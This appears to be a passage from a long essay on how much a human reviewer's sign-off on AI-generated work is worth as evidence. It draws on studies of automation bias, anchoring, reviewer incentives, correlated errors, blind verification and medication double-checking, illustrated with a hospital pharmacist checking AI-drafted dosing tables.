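Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, a 2026 look back at the experiment, calls its results clear and striking, which is too strong for the yes-or-no decisions. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies with AI advice, found that people's final accuracy rose weakly as the AI got better. People who knew the AI's accuracy improved on their first judgements by four percentage points, while those who didn't know it improved by only one, which could be chance. The evidence that people adjust their effort to the AI's quality is therefore stronger than the evidence that a better AI makes their final decisions worse.

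### The price of vigilance

A reviewer seldom bears the whole loss from a missed error. If the hospital loses 600 minutes to an error and the pharmacist loses only 60, a 27-minute check saves the pharmacist time only when more than 45 per cent of tables are wrong.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task himself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check. He has no bias and knows how good the AI is, but he chooses what suits him rather than the institution. In the model, AI improves the results of workers who are good at finding errors, but those who are bad at it may pass on the AI's output unchecked and do worse than they did alone. A small improvement in the AI can move a worker from doing the whole task himself to checking none of it. If workers overestimate the AI, more of them pass on unchecked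 output and do worse.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one clinician from a set of chest X-ray data. The clinician alone matched the experts on all 14 findings in 17 of 38 cases, and the AI alone did so in 14 cases. With the AI, the clinician did so in 15 cases and took about two-thirds as long as when working alone. Under the model, the clinician caught about 9 per cent of the AI's errors, which would make the likelihood ratio of a sign-off about 1.1. But this estimate depends on a difference of one case and is meant only to show how data could be used in the model.

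The hospital could try to close the gap with pay. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, showed in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI improves. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. A sensible manager may respond by delaying a better AI, using it without human review, or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

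Suppose the hospital pays the pharmacist a bonus for every correct table. Checking a table catches any error but takes effort that he values at $10. If one table in ten is wrong, checking raises his chance of the bonus by ten percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $100 to make checking worthwhile for him. The minimum rises to $1,000 if one table in 100 is wrong, and to $10,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. The hospital would pay this bonus on nearly every table whether he checked or not, because nearly every table is correct.

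In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove more generally that when pay rises in a straight line with accuracy, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to 1 ÷ the error rate. More elaborate rules may slow the growth, but no payment that depends only on whether the work is correct can stop it, including payments based on random spot checks or agreement with other reviewers. The proof assumes that the hospital can't fine the pharmacist, so it doesn't settle how far liability could help.

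Yin and colleagues propose paying people to find planted errors. If 5 per cent of tables contain one and the pharmacist earns $200 for each he catches, checking a table earns him $10 on average, however good the software is. This costs the hospital about $10 a table. The scheme works only if he can't tell which tables contain planted errors, because otherwise he could check those and sign the rest without checking them.

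### Looking less and missing more

Even a reviewer who looks just as hard may miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. Psychologists have found that in visual search, people miss a larger share of targets when few images contain one, which they call the low-prevalence effect. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, applies this to AI output and writes that when errors are rare, reviewers check less and also miss a disproportionate share of them.

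A careful reviewer could do this too. Suppose the pharmacist notices an odd-looking dose of a kind that is nine times as common in wrong tables as in correct ones. If one table in ten is wrong, this table now has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong, and he sends it back. If one in 100 is wrong, the chance is about 8 per cent, and he may let it go, even though he read the table just as carefully. If letting more such tables through lowered his detection rate from 80 to 50 per cent and his false-alarm rate from 10 to 1 per cent, the likelihood ratio of his sign-off would fall from 4.5 to about 2.

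Because the software recorded every lookup, Lijo could tell whether reviewers missed more errors because they checked less or because they caught fewer with the same amount of checking. The AI reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it. All 16 missed errors came from reviews that never looked up such a line, so the over-trusting reviewers missed more only because they checked less. But comparing a figure with the accounts takes less judgement than deciding whether a dose looks odd. The test also included too few wrong drafts at low error rates to show a low-prevalence effect. Dell'Acqua's experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations for people, since recruiters who spent less time on a résumé may also have needed a stronger reason to overrule the AI.

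More time or pay could make the pharmacist look longer, but he would still have good reason to think an odd dose is probably fine. Frequent seeded errors might help with both problems, because they give him a reason to look and make an odd dose more likely to be wrong.

### When trusting the tool is the better policy

Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have made better decisions if they had trusted the AI more. They were right about 74 per cent of the time when working with an AI that was right about 85 per cent of the time, so their disagreements with it lowered accuracy overall. Their agreement was still some evidence that a recommendation was correct, with a ratio of roughly 1.6. If they had copied every recommendation, their agreement would have been worth nothing as evidence.

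The same can happen on the ward. Suppose the software gets 990 tables in 1,000 right, while a pharmacist who works out the doses himself gets 950 right, and their mistakes are unrelated. If he replaces the software's table with his own whenever they differ, he corrects about 10 wrong tables and spoils about 50 correct ones. The tables on which they agree are at least 99.9 per cent correct, so his agreement is excellent evidence, but only 950 of the tables that reach the ward are right. If he signs everything unread, 990 are right and his initials have a likelihood ratio of 1. (He could do better than either by treating each disagreement as a reason to look again.)

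Checking can also take more money and time than it is worth. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review 20 briefs that a smaller model had written, with no errors planted in them. Sonnet checked every line and corrected nothing. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs itself and took 3.2 times as long. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, a researcher named Moehring suggests that firms may get better results by fully automating the decisions on which the AI is confident. People could then concentrate on the harder cases instead of being nominally involved in all of them.

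So a pharmacist can be right to defer to the software, and patients can be safer for it, even though his initials then give the nurse no evidence about her table. But the hospital may mistake his initials for a second safeguard and accept software it would have rejected if it had known nobody was checking.

Someone also has to check whether the software deserves this trust, and nobody will if every reviewer defers to it from the start. Lijo calculates that reviewers would have to audit about 67 drafts and find no errors to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 4.5 per cent, and about 350 to be equally confident that it is below 0.85 per cent.

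### Less review, no more reverts

Some evidence from software suggests that less checking may do little harm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The number of reviewers grew more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer handled about twice as many.

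The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share approved by a person without comment stayed at about half. Over the same period, the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

The share of pull requests that reverted earlier work fell slightly, whereas we would expect it to have risen if human review had been stopping many serious errors. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix in the next two weeks than with a new feature. He and colleagues take these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

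The study is evidence against the idea that less human checking soon leads to visibly worse work. It is less informative about how well a human approval indicates that a change is correct, because automated reviewers may have caught errors that people used to catch, or people may never have caught many. It doesn't compare how often reviewers approved good and bad changes.

It also does not show that reviewers checked less because they trusted the AI. After the company set its target, AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer between first human review and merging. The number of changes waiting may explain the thinner review better than trust does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in public AI projects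 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 per cent of their early-2024 level for changes made with AI, and to 46 per cent for changes made without it.

A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem and decides to undo the change instead of repairing it. Reverts miss undiscovered security holes, bugs fixed in a later patch, and code that works but will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues say that their measures cover only a short period and can miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems. They add that the share of reverts can fall because the number of changes grows, and reverts per developer did rise, though more slowly than the number of pull requests.

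Revert rates also depend on which changes people compare. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes a system that approves some changes automatically, and developers revert those a third as often as other changes. The system accepts only changes it rates as low-risk, so this difference doesn't show that automatic approval is three times as good as human review.

Patent offices allow a more thorough test of reviewers' decisions, because a patent's validity can be questioned long after an examiner grants it. Naito cites research on examiners whose promotions gave them less time for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

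## Is a check independent if the reviewer starts from the AI's answer?

A pharmacist with plenty of time and a good reason to look can still miss an error because he has already read the software's draft. Suppose that, without seeing the drafts, he would work out the right doses for 80 of every 100 tables the software gets wrong. If reading the draft first makes the same pharmacist give up half of those right answers, he catches only 40 of the 100 wrong tables. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent in both cases, the likelihood ratio of his sign-off falls from 4.75 to about 1.6.

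His mistakes can become tied to the software's in several ways:

- He sees the software's dose before working out his own. He then tends to look for reasons why it is right, and to settle on something close to it.
- He relies on the software's explanation. It covers the steps the software took, so it draws his attention away from a step that is missing, such as an adjustment for dialysis.
- He uses the same sources. If the software took its doses from an outdated guideline and he checks them against that guideline, the figures will match.
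- He checks the table with the same AI model or a similar one. A second model that learned from much the same text may make the same mistake and pass the table.
- He misreads the task in the same way. If the request was for "patients with poor kidney function" and he and the software both left out patients on dialysis, he is comparing the table with the wrong requirement.

Working out the doses before opening the draft keeps the draft and its explanation from influencing the reviewer's calculation. An outdated guideline or a misread request would still mislead him.

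### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is when a figure that people have already seen pulls their own estimate towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured this in pathology experts by comparing their estimates with and without AI advice. On average, they moved about halfway from their own estimate to the AI's, and they seemed to give the AI's advice more weight under time pressure.

A shift of that size can turn a rejection into an approval. Suppose the pharmacist would calculate 300 milligrams and the draft lists 400. He sends back any dose that differs from his own by more than 60 milligrams. Without anchoring, the gap is 100 milligrams and he rejects the draft. If reading the draft first moves his estimate halfway, to 350, the gap shrinks to 50 and he approves it. The same shift helps when the draft is right and his own figure is wrong, because it prevents a false alarm.

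In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues tested whether it matters when reviewers see an AI's answer. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's readings with the X-rays. The other eight recorded their own diagnoses first, then saw the AI's readings and could revise their diagnoses. Those who saw the AI's readings from the start reported 71 per cent of the findings it flagged, compared with 65 per cent for those who judged first. The difference came mostly from less urgent findings; for those that needed immediate care, the figures were 67 and 65 per cent.

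A radiologist's agreement was about equally strong evidence that the AI was correct whether the radiologist saw the AI's reading at once or judged first. On the findings with the most reliable reference diagnoses, radiologists who saw the AI's readings at once agreed with 96 per cent of its correct readings and 38 per cent of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.5. Those who judged first agreed with 94 and 34 per cent, a ratio of about 2.8. With so few radiologists, the difference between the ratios could easily be due to chance.

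The radiologists who judged first revised only 70 of 10,560 diagnoses after seeing the AI's answers, so almost all of their agreement with it was between two separate readings. Even so, they also made about a third of the AI's mistakes. Fogliato and colleagues had chosen many X-rays that experts disagreed about, and an ambiguous image can mislead a person and an AI separately.

The order mattered much more in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 150 people without professional training read witness statements and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. In the last of three cases, a supposed AI system gave a rating that contradicted the statements. In that case, 66 per cent of the people who judged before seeing the system's rating rated the defendant correctly, compared with 37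 per cent of those who judged afterwards.

Most of that advantage then disappeared. After the people who had judged first were shown the AI's rating and had to confirm or change it, only 43 per cent chose the right one, compared with 34 per cent of those who had started from the AI's rating, a difference that could be due to chance. The first judgment was therefore much better evidence than the final one. If a hospital asks its pharmacist to choose a dose before reading the AI's draft, then overwrites that choice with the dose he approves afterwards, it loses the more independent opinion.

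Experience can protect people from anchoring. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an AI wrongly marked aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) on some brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated these scans clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated them clear in 19 of 30 readings with or without the AI.

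People can also be more sceptical of an AI than of a colleague. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, showed four radiologists the marks that either an AI or another radiologist had made on mammograms. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Most of these corrections removed the AI's false alarms, some of which may have been easy to dismiss. The radiologists also corrected more errors when they knew whether an AI or a person had made the first reading. In total, they corrected 213 of 446 wrong first readings and changed 68 of 1,314 correct ones to wrong ones. They were therefore about 1.8 times as likely to agree with a correct first reading as with a wrong one (the likelihood ratio).

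### Explanations as an aid to checking

Software often gives the reviewer something to check an answer against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three such aids. An AI system had extracted facts from news articles about conservation research, and 162 members of the public judged whether each answer was correct. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three passages most relevant to the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation but no article. On average, 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, and the researchers had made these plausible, for example by giving the wrong figures for how much feeding predators had helped a threatened bird.

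| Aid | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of approval | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 3.5 | 46 |
| Source passages | 81% | 16% | 4.4 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.6 | 25 |

(The first three columns are estimates from the average accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report for each group.)

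People with the explanations caught significantly fewer errors than either of the other groups. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy could have missed this. The three groups judged 86, 83 and 81 per cent of answers correctly, and those differences could be due to chance. The people with explanations accepted nearly every answer, which is usually right when 70 per cent of the answers are correct. They were also about as confident in their judgments as the others.

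The explanations made the participants' judgments depend on the AI's in two ways. The same model extracted the answers and wrote the explanations, though the participants read that "a different AI" would check each answer. The researchers had also told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones. Sometimes it explained why an answer was wrong instead, but it must often have given people a reason to accept an error.

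This was a severe test because the explanation replaced the source. An explanation shown beside the relevant passages might do less harm, and professionals might be harder to persuade than members of the public.

### Records of what an agent did

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, such as searching websites and filling in forms. Many agents show the user a trace, a record of their reasoning and actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people find errors using traces from an agent called Magentic-UI.

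In the first study, participants gave the agent several tasks and reviewed its work. Ten of the 12 attempts to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong result. In a pizza-ordering task, the participant believed the log, which recorded that the agent had put three items in the cart, but the cart held only two.

The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary built around the task's specification. For the third study, the researchers designed a new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

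Participants found errors faster with the new display, by about 0.65 standard deviations (a measure of how much results vary from person to person). Their accuracy improved by only 0.18 standard deviations, which Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues don't consider meaningful. When participants missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right. The study had twelve participants, too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy. Still, a reviewer could become faster and more confident without his approval becoming better evidence that the work is correct.

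Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. But an agent can follow a reasonable plan and still misread a price on one page. A trace describes what the agent did, so it may not show that the agent skipped a page it should have opened. To find that kind of error, the reviewer has to think about what the task required before reading the trace.

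### Shared sources and shared blind spots

Even a careful comparison of two figures tells a reviewer almost nothing if both come from the same faulty calculation. *Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) describes 48 AI-written reports on errors in forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. For each report, a model chose a calculation, ran it in a computational notebook and quoted a figure. The quoted figure matched the notebook's latest output in 43 reports, but in 35 of those both were wrong.

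Only eight of the 48 reports were correct. A reviewer who approved every report that matched its notebook would have approved all eight, along with 35 of the 40 wrong ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.14. His approval would have raised the probability that a report was correct from 17 to 19 per cent. Bui and Mai found the shared errors by recalculating every figure from the original measurements.

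Having a different model review the work doesn't guarantee an independent check either. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gave two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, scientific manuscripts that contained known errors. Pixtral-Large caught about 70 per cent of the invalid statistical claims, and Qwen2.5-VL caught far fewer. Neither caught any of the errors that reversed the direction of a trend. If a researcher used one of them to write a paper and the other to check it, a reversed trend would probably get through.

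People may notice different things than AI systems do. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), human reviewers and AI systems flagged largely different paragraphs of research papers. This suggests that a pharmacist who reads the table himself can add something that would be lost if he only passed on a second model's verdict. It doesn't show who was right, since a flagged paragraph may be sound.

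### Models that answer well and models that review well

Bui and Mai's main experiment tested whether an AI model that answers questions well on its own also reviews answers well. Four models answered 2,000 multiple-choice exam questions from a set on which many models disagreed. Each then reviewed the other three models' answers and justifications. Because the reviewers were models, the results can't be assumed to hold for people.

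Two of the models, Haiku-4-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, each got 803 of 1,000 test questions right on their own. Both then reviewed answers from a third model, Haiku-5-5, which had got 786 right.

| Reviewer | Right alone | Errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku-4-5 | 803 | 98 | 122 | 762 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 803 | 93 | 66 | 813 |

The two reviewers were equally accurate alone, but one made the answers worse and the other made them better. Yet when either reviewer left an answer unchanged, this was about equally strong evidence that the answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of at least about 1.6. Haiku-4-5 changed more right answers to wrong ones, but such false alarms hardly affect how strong an approval is as evidence.

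A group that picks a reviewer by its solo score can therefore choose badly. Across the four sets of answers, Bui and Mai gained 2.9 percentage points of accuracy by choosing based on the reviewed answers instead. GPT-5.4-mini's answers were 4.8 points more accurate when left unreviewed than after review by the reviewer with the best solo score.

*Review Rarely Beats the Stronger Model* (Zhang and Shrestha, 2026) gives an example of a capable model failing as a reviewer. The task was to count the whole numbers below 1,000 that have exactly three divisors. These are the squares of the primes up to 31, so there are 11. A weaker model left out 31 and answered 10. Qwen3-8B, a stronger model, answered 11 when it worked alone. When it reviewed the weaker model's answer, it wrote down the correct limit of 31, but then repeated the weaker model's list, which stopped at 29, and answered 10.

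Zhang and Shrestha tested 48 pairs of models and found that reviewers often gave up a right answer after reading the other model's wrong one. On questions that the reviewer got right alone and the other model got wrong, the stronger model of a pair finished with the right answer only 40 per cent of the time as reviewer, and the weaker model only 17 per cent. When reviewers saw their own earlier answer instead, they kept more than 90 per cent of their right answers, so the loss came from reading the other model's answer rather than from taking a second look.

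Telling a reviewing model to commit to its own answer first didn't help in the few cases Zhang and Shrestha tested. The reviewer could already see the other model's answer, and on mathematics problems it often skipped this step. In Fogliato and colleagues' study, by contrast, radiologists couldn't see the AI's readings until they had recorded their own. A hospital that wants a separate judgment from its pharmacist should hide the AI's draft until the pharmacist has recorded that judgment, since an instruction to ignore the draft may not be enough.

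### Blind verification of fingerprints

Fingerprint examiners learned how much this matters from a mistaken match. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators, and a computer search of the FBI's database produced a list of similar prints. One belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An FBI examiner declared a match, and two colleagues and a court-appointed outside examiner agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield and held him for two weeks before the Spanish police matched the print to another man.

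The US Justice Department's Inspector General reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the two prints were unusually similar, as expected when a computer has searched millions of prints for the closest ones. The review also found that the FBI examiners had let Mayfield's print influence what they saw in the blurred print from the bag, and that the verifier knew a colleague had already declared a match. The examiners had all started from the same computer-selected candidate, just as a pharmacist starts from the software's dose.

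In the same year, Dror, Charlton and Péron reported an experiment with five experienced examiners. They gave each examiner a pair of prints that the same examiner had matched years earlier, but said it was the pair from the Mayfield error. The sample was tiny, but four of the five departed from their earlier decisions. Three now said that the prints didn't match, and one couldn't decide.

Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) gave some examiners another person's conclusions before they compared fingerprints. These examiners made fewer errors than those given none, but they also reached fewer definite conclusions. Novices were more easily led into mistakes than the examiners were. A prior conclusion may therefore make professionals more hesitant rather than lead them to copy it.

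After the Mayfield case, the FBI introduced blind verification for some cases, including those that depend on a single print from a crime scene. The second examiner compares the prints without knowing what the first one concluded. This works only if the choice of cases doesn't reveal the first examiner's conclusion. If a laboratory sends only its matches for verification, the second examiner knows that the first one found a match.

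*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, the largest comparison of blind and open checking, used records of more than 1.1 million women in England whose mammograms were examined by two readers. When the second reader could see that the first had recalled a woman for more tests, the second was more likely to recall her too. With blinding, readers recalled fewer women overall, with no clear difference in the number of cancers found, and a slightly larger share of the recalled women had cancer (22.1 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent without blinding). Readers were not randomly assigned to blind or open checking, so other differences may explain part of these results.

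### What a blind first judgment costs

The obvious drawback of judging first is the extra work. In a study by Fogliato and colleagues, radiologists took almost the same time either way, averaging 189 seconds per image when they saw the AI's readings at once and 191 when they judged first. But both groups had to examine the whole image anyway. A pharmacist who recalculates every dose before opening the AI's draft does all the work that the software was meant to save.

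A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer may also ignore good advice. The AI in the veterinary study was more accurate than the radiologists, yet those who had already recorded a diagnosis changed it in only 5 per cent of the cases where the AI disagreed. They found the AI useful for 17 per cent of images, compared with 36 per cent for radiologists who hadn't recorded one first. When they reported something the AI hadn't flagged, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. In Agudo and colleagues' first experiment, the AI got two cases right. Of the people who saw its rating first, 63 per cent judged both cases correctly, compared with 35 per cent of those who judged first.

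A hospital could reduce the labour by having the pharmacist work out only some of the doses blind. Suppose a table has 60 cells and he calculates five, chosen at random, before he opens it. Those five have only a one in 12 chance of including a slip in a single cell, but an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of 20 cells made wrong by a bad assumption. He will notice that error if he doesn't share the assumption.

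Another option is to have the AI check the human's work. ESR's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs* describes software that compares a chest X-ray with the radiologist's finished report. In 0.1 per cent of 25,104 X-rays, it helped identify confirmed, clinically relevant findings that the radiologist had missed. This keeps the radiologist's judgment independent of the AI's, but a person still has to write the first report.

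Blind judgments would also show whether reviewers' own judgment changes over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) found that radiologists' disagreements with an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs fell sharply in the first two years of use. The radiologists may have been deferring to the AI more, or learning when to trust it. If a hospital occasionally withheld the AI's reading, it could see whether the radiologists had become better at finding clots themselves.

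### Reading the AI's reasons critically

A reviewer who starts from the AI's answer can still make a partly independent check by comparing it with material that could contradict it. In the study by Irons and colleagues, all three groups saw the AI's answer before they judged it. The people who compared the answer with the article or passages from it caught roughly three-quarters or more of the errors, so seeing the answer first didn't ruin their judgment.

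A pharmacist who reads the software's derivation adds evidence if he is more likely to object to a bad derivation than to a good one, which is Goldman's condition for a second opinion to count. He might trace the formula to the original study and find that it excluded patients on dialysis. Although he got the formula from the software, the software didn't influence the study.

Critical reading can even catch errors that a blind calculation would miss. If the pharmacist habitually uses the same unsuitable formula as the software, his separate figures will match the draft. Seeing the formula and its assumptions written out may make him question it.

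If a reviewer sees the AI's answer first, the independence of his check depends partly on what he does next. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents explained why they changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. They sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, which they could then examine in the image. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment. A pharmacist who becomes more confident in a dose for that reason has no new evidence that the dose is correct.

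## Do several human sign-offs count for more than one?

A hospital that doubts one pharmacist's initials can ask a second pharmacist to initial the table too. Suppose each pharmacist catches half of the wrong tables and, to keep the arithmetic simple, never rejects a correct one. One sign-off has a likelihood ratio of 2 (1 ÷ 0.5). If their misses are unrelated, both approve a quarter of the wrong tables, so their joint approval has a ratio of 4 (1 ÷ 0.25). A nurse who starts out 90 per cent confident that the table is correct should be 94.7 per cent confident after one sign-off and 97.3 per cent after two. If the second pharmacist simply copies the first, the ratio stays at 2 and the nurse's confidence should stay at 94.7 per cent.

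Now suppose that 30 per cent of the wrong tables contain an error that no pharmacist in the hospital could see, perhaps because they all learned the same mistaken rule. A pharmacist who still catches half of all wrong tables must catch about 71 per cent of the visible errors. Two such pharmacists together miss only 8 per cent of the visible errors but all of the invisible ones, so about 36 per cent of wrong tables get past them both.

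| Pharmacists who approve | Ratio if misses are unrelated | Ratio if 30% of errors are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 3.3 |

However many pharmacists sign, the ratio can't rise above 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, and the nurse can't become more than about 96.8 per cent confident.

Errors don't have to be completely invisible to have this effect. If 60 per cent of errors are slips and the rest are wrong assumptions, the pharmacist who catches 90 per cent of slips and 10 per cent of wrong assumptions catches 58 per cent of errors overall. Adding a colleague with the same strengths raises the total to only 67 per cent, compared with 82 per cent if their misses were unrelated. In general, the chance that two such reviewers both miss an error is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance in their miss rate across errors.

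A colleague with the opposite strengths, who catches 10 per cent of slips and 90 per cent of wrong assumptions, catches only 42 per cent of all errors alone, but the two reviewers together catch 91 per cent. A hospital choosing a second reviewer should therefore care less about how many errors a candidate catches overall than about how many they catch that the first reviewer would miss.

### Juries and shared evidence

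The best-known argument for consulting more people is Condorcet's jury theorem. As Dietrich and Spiekermann explain in *Jury Theorems*, it assumes that every juror has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that jurors are right or wrong independently of one another. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority in a jury of three is right 65 per cent of the time, and in a jury of 101 about 98 per cent.

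Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that the promise of near-certainty fails in almost all real cases, because jurors' votes have common causes. Jurors hear the same witnesses and sit in the same hot room. If an innocent defendant looks exactly like the murderer in security camera footage, most jurors will probably get the case wrong, and enlarging the jury won't help. Under assumptions that allow for such cases, Dietrich and Spiekermann find that larger groups are still more reliable, but their reliability levels off below certainty. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement* (2022) similarly concludes that a group still does better than its average member if the dependence between votes is moderate.

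Influence within the group also matters. Suppose some jurors follow an opinion leader and the rest vote independently. If jurors are right 60 per cent of the time on their own, adding more of them no longer makes the majority almost certain to be right once each juror has more than a one in six chance of following the leader.

A dosing table usually needs every reviewer's approval, not a majority's, but common causes limit the evidence in the same way. *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) gives an example in which two friends, Alex and Jessie, both predict a storm. The listener first thinks a storm is 50 per cent likely, and Alex's prediction raises that to 68 per cent. Jessie's agreement raises it further, to 82 per cent if she relied on a different weather report from Alex but only to 76 per cent if she relied on the same one. Her agreement therefore has a likelihood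 ratio of about 2.1 with different reports and 1.5 with a shared one.

The weather reports in this example are right 80 per cent of the time, so friends who had all read the same report could not make the listener more than 80 per cent confident, however many of them there were. There is a similar limit on how much confidence a nurse can take from pharmacists who check a table against the same guideline. The nurse may overlook this limit, since Pilditch and colleagues cite experiments in which people failed to appreciate how much sources with shared evidence repeat one another.

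Shared evidence can sometimes help. When nobody knows how reliable an instrument is, a second matching reading from it can be stronger evidence than a reading from a different instrument, because it suggests that the first wasn't just noise.

### Programs that failed together

People can also make the same mistake without sharing a source or speaking to each other. In N-version programming, a method from 1978 for making software safer, several people separately write a program for the same task, and the system uses the answer that most of the programs give. Engineers who calculated the method's benefits assumed that the programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

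Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that used simulated radar data to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random test cases and compared the results with a heavily tested reference program's.

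The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 127 or so we would expect from their individual failure rates if the failures were unrelated. On two of the tests, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than that average. One program from the University of Virginia failed on 323 tests. A program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of them, although it failed on fewer than one test in 1,000 overall. If an engineer had checked the Virginia program against the Irvine one, and both had given the same wrong answers, the comparison would have revealed none of the Virginia program's failures.

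Knight and Leveson don't blame the specification for the errors the students shared. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student tested for only one of these. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gave wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. The students also gave similar answers when asked which parts of the problem were hardest. Similarly, two pharmacists could both forget an adjustment for dialysis for the same reason, even if each calculated the doses alone.

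The experiment used short programs for a single problem, written mostly by people with less than a year of professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the method may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless. Their result has become relevant again because language models have made programs easy to write. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started to experiment with generating many versions from one specification.

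### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals have long required two nurses to check certain drugs. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital (*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*). The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely did them independently. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a research review, reports that about 1 per cent of the checks in that study were fully independent.

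Most of the checks were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second. For example, the first might say the dose aloud before the second looked at the order. Westbrook and colleagues found that primed double-checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors compared with checks by a single nurse. The double-checks took an average of 6.4 minutes each.

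Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were less common and less serious when nurses double-checked a drug without being required to. A nurse who asks for an optional check may have a real doubt about the dose, and a colleague may take the request more seriously. But careful nurses may ask for more checks and make fewer errors anyway, and an observational study can't separate these explanations.

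*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing staff on children's wards, helps explain the primed checks. The hospital required two nurses to sign for each drug, and primed checking developed as a way to satisfy that rule. The study calls the process "performative at best". Nurses were short of time and staff, and some thought a full second check pointless for a familiar drug and patient. One said of an unchanged dose that "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today".

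The nurses did few independent checks, so Westbrook and colleagues' results are strong evidence against two signatures as hospitals usually collect them, but weak evidence against independent checking. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review of earlier research, which found too little evidence to say whether double-checking is better than single-checking, partly because most comparisons hadn't defined or measured independence.

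Outside medicine, McMullan, Aryal and colleagues (2025) compared independent and joint checks in *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task*. They had 198 people work in pairs for 32 minutes to spot trains on the wrong route. Pairs who checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. This supports separate checks over joint ones, but it doesn't show how much either adds to a single person's check.

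### Less effort when someone else is checking

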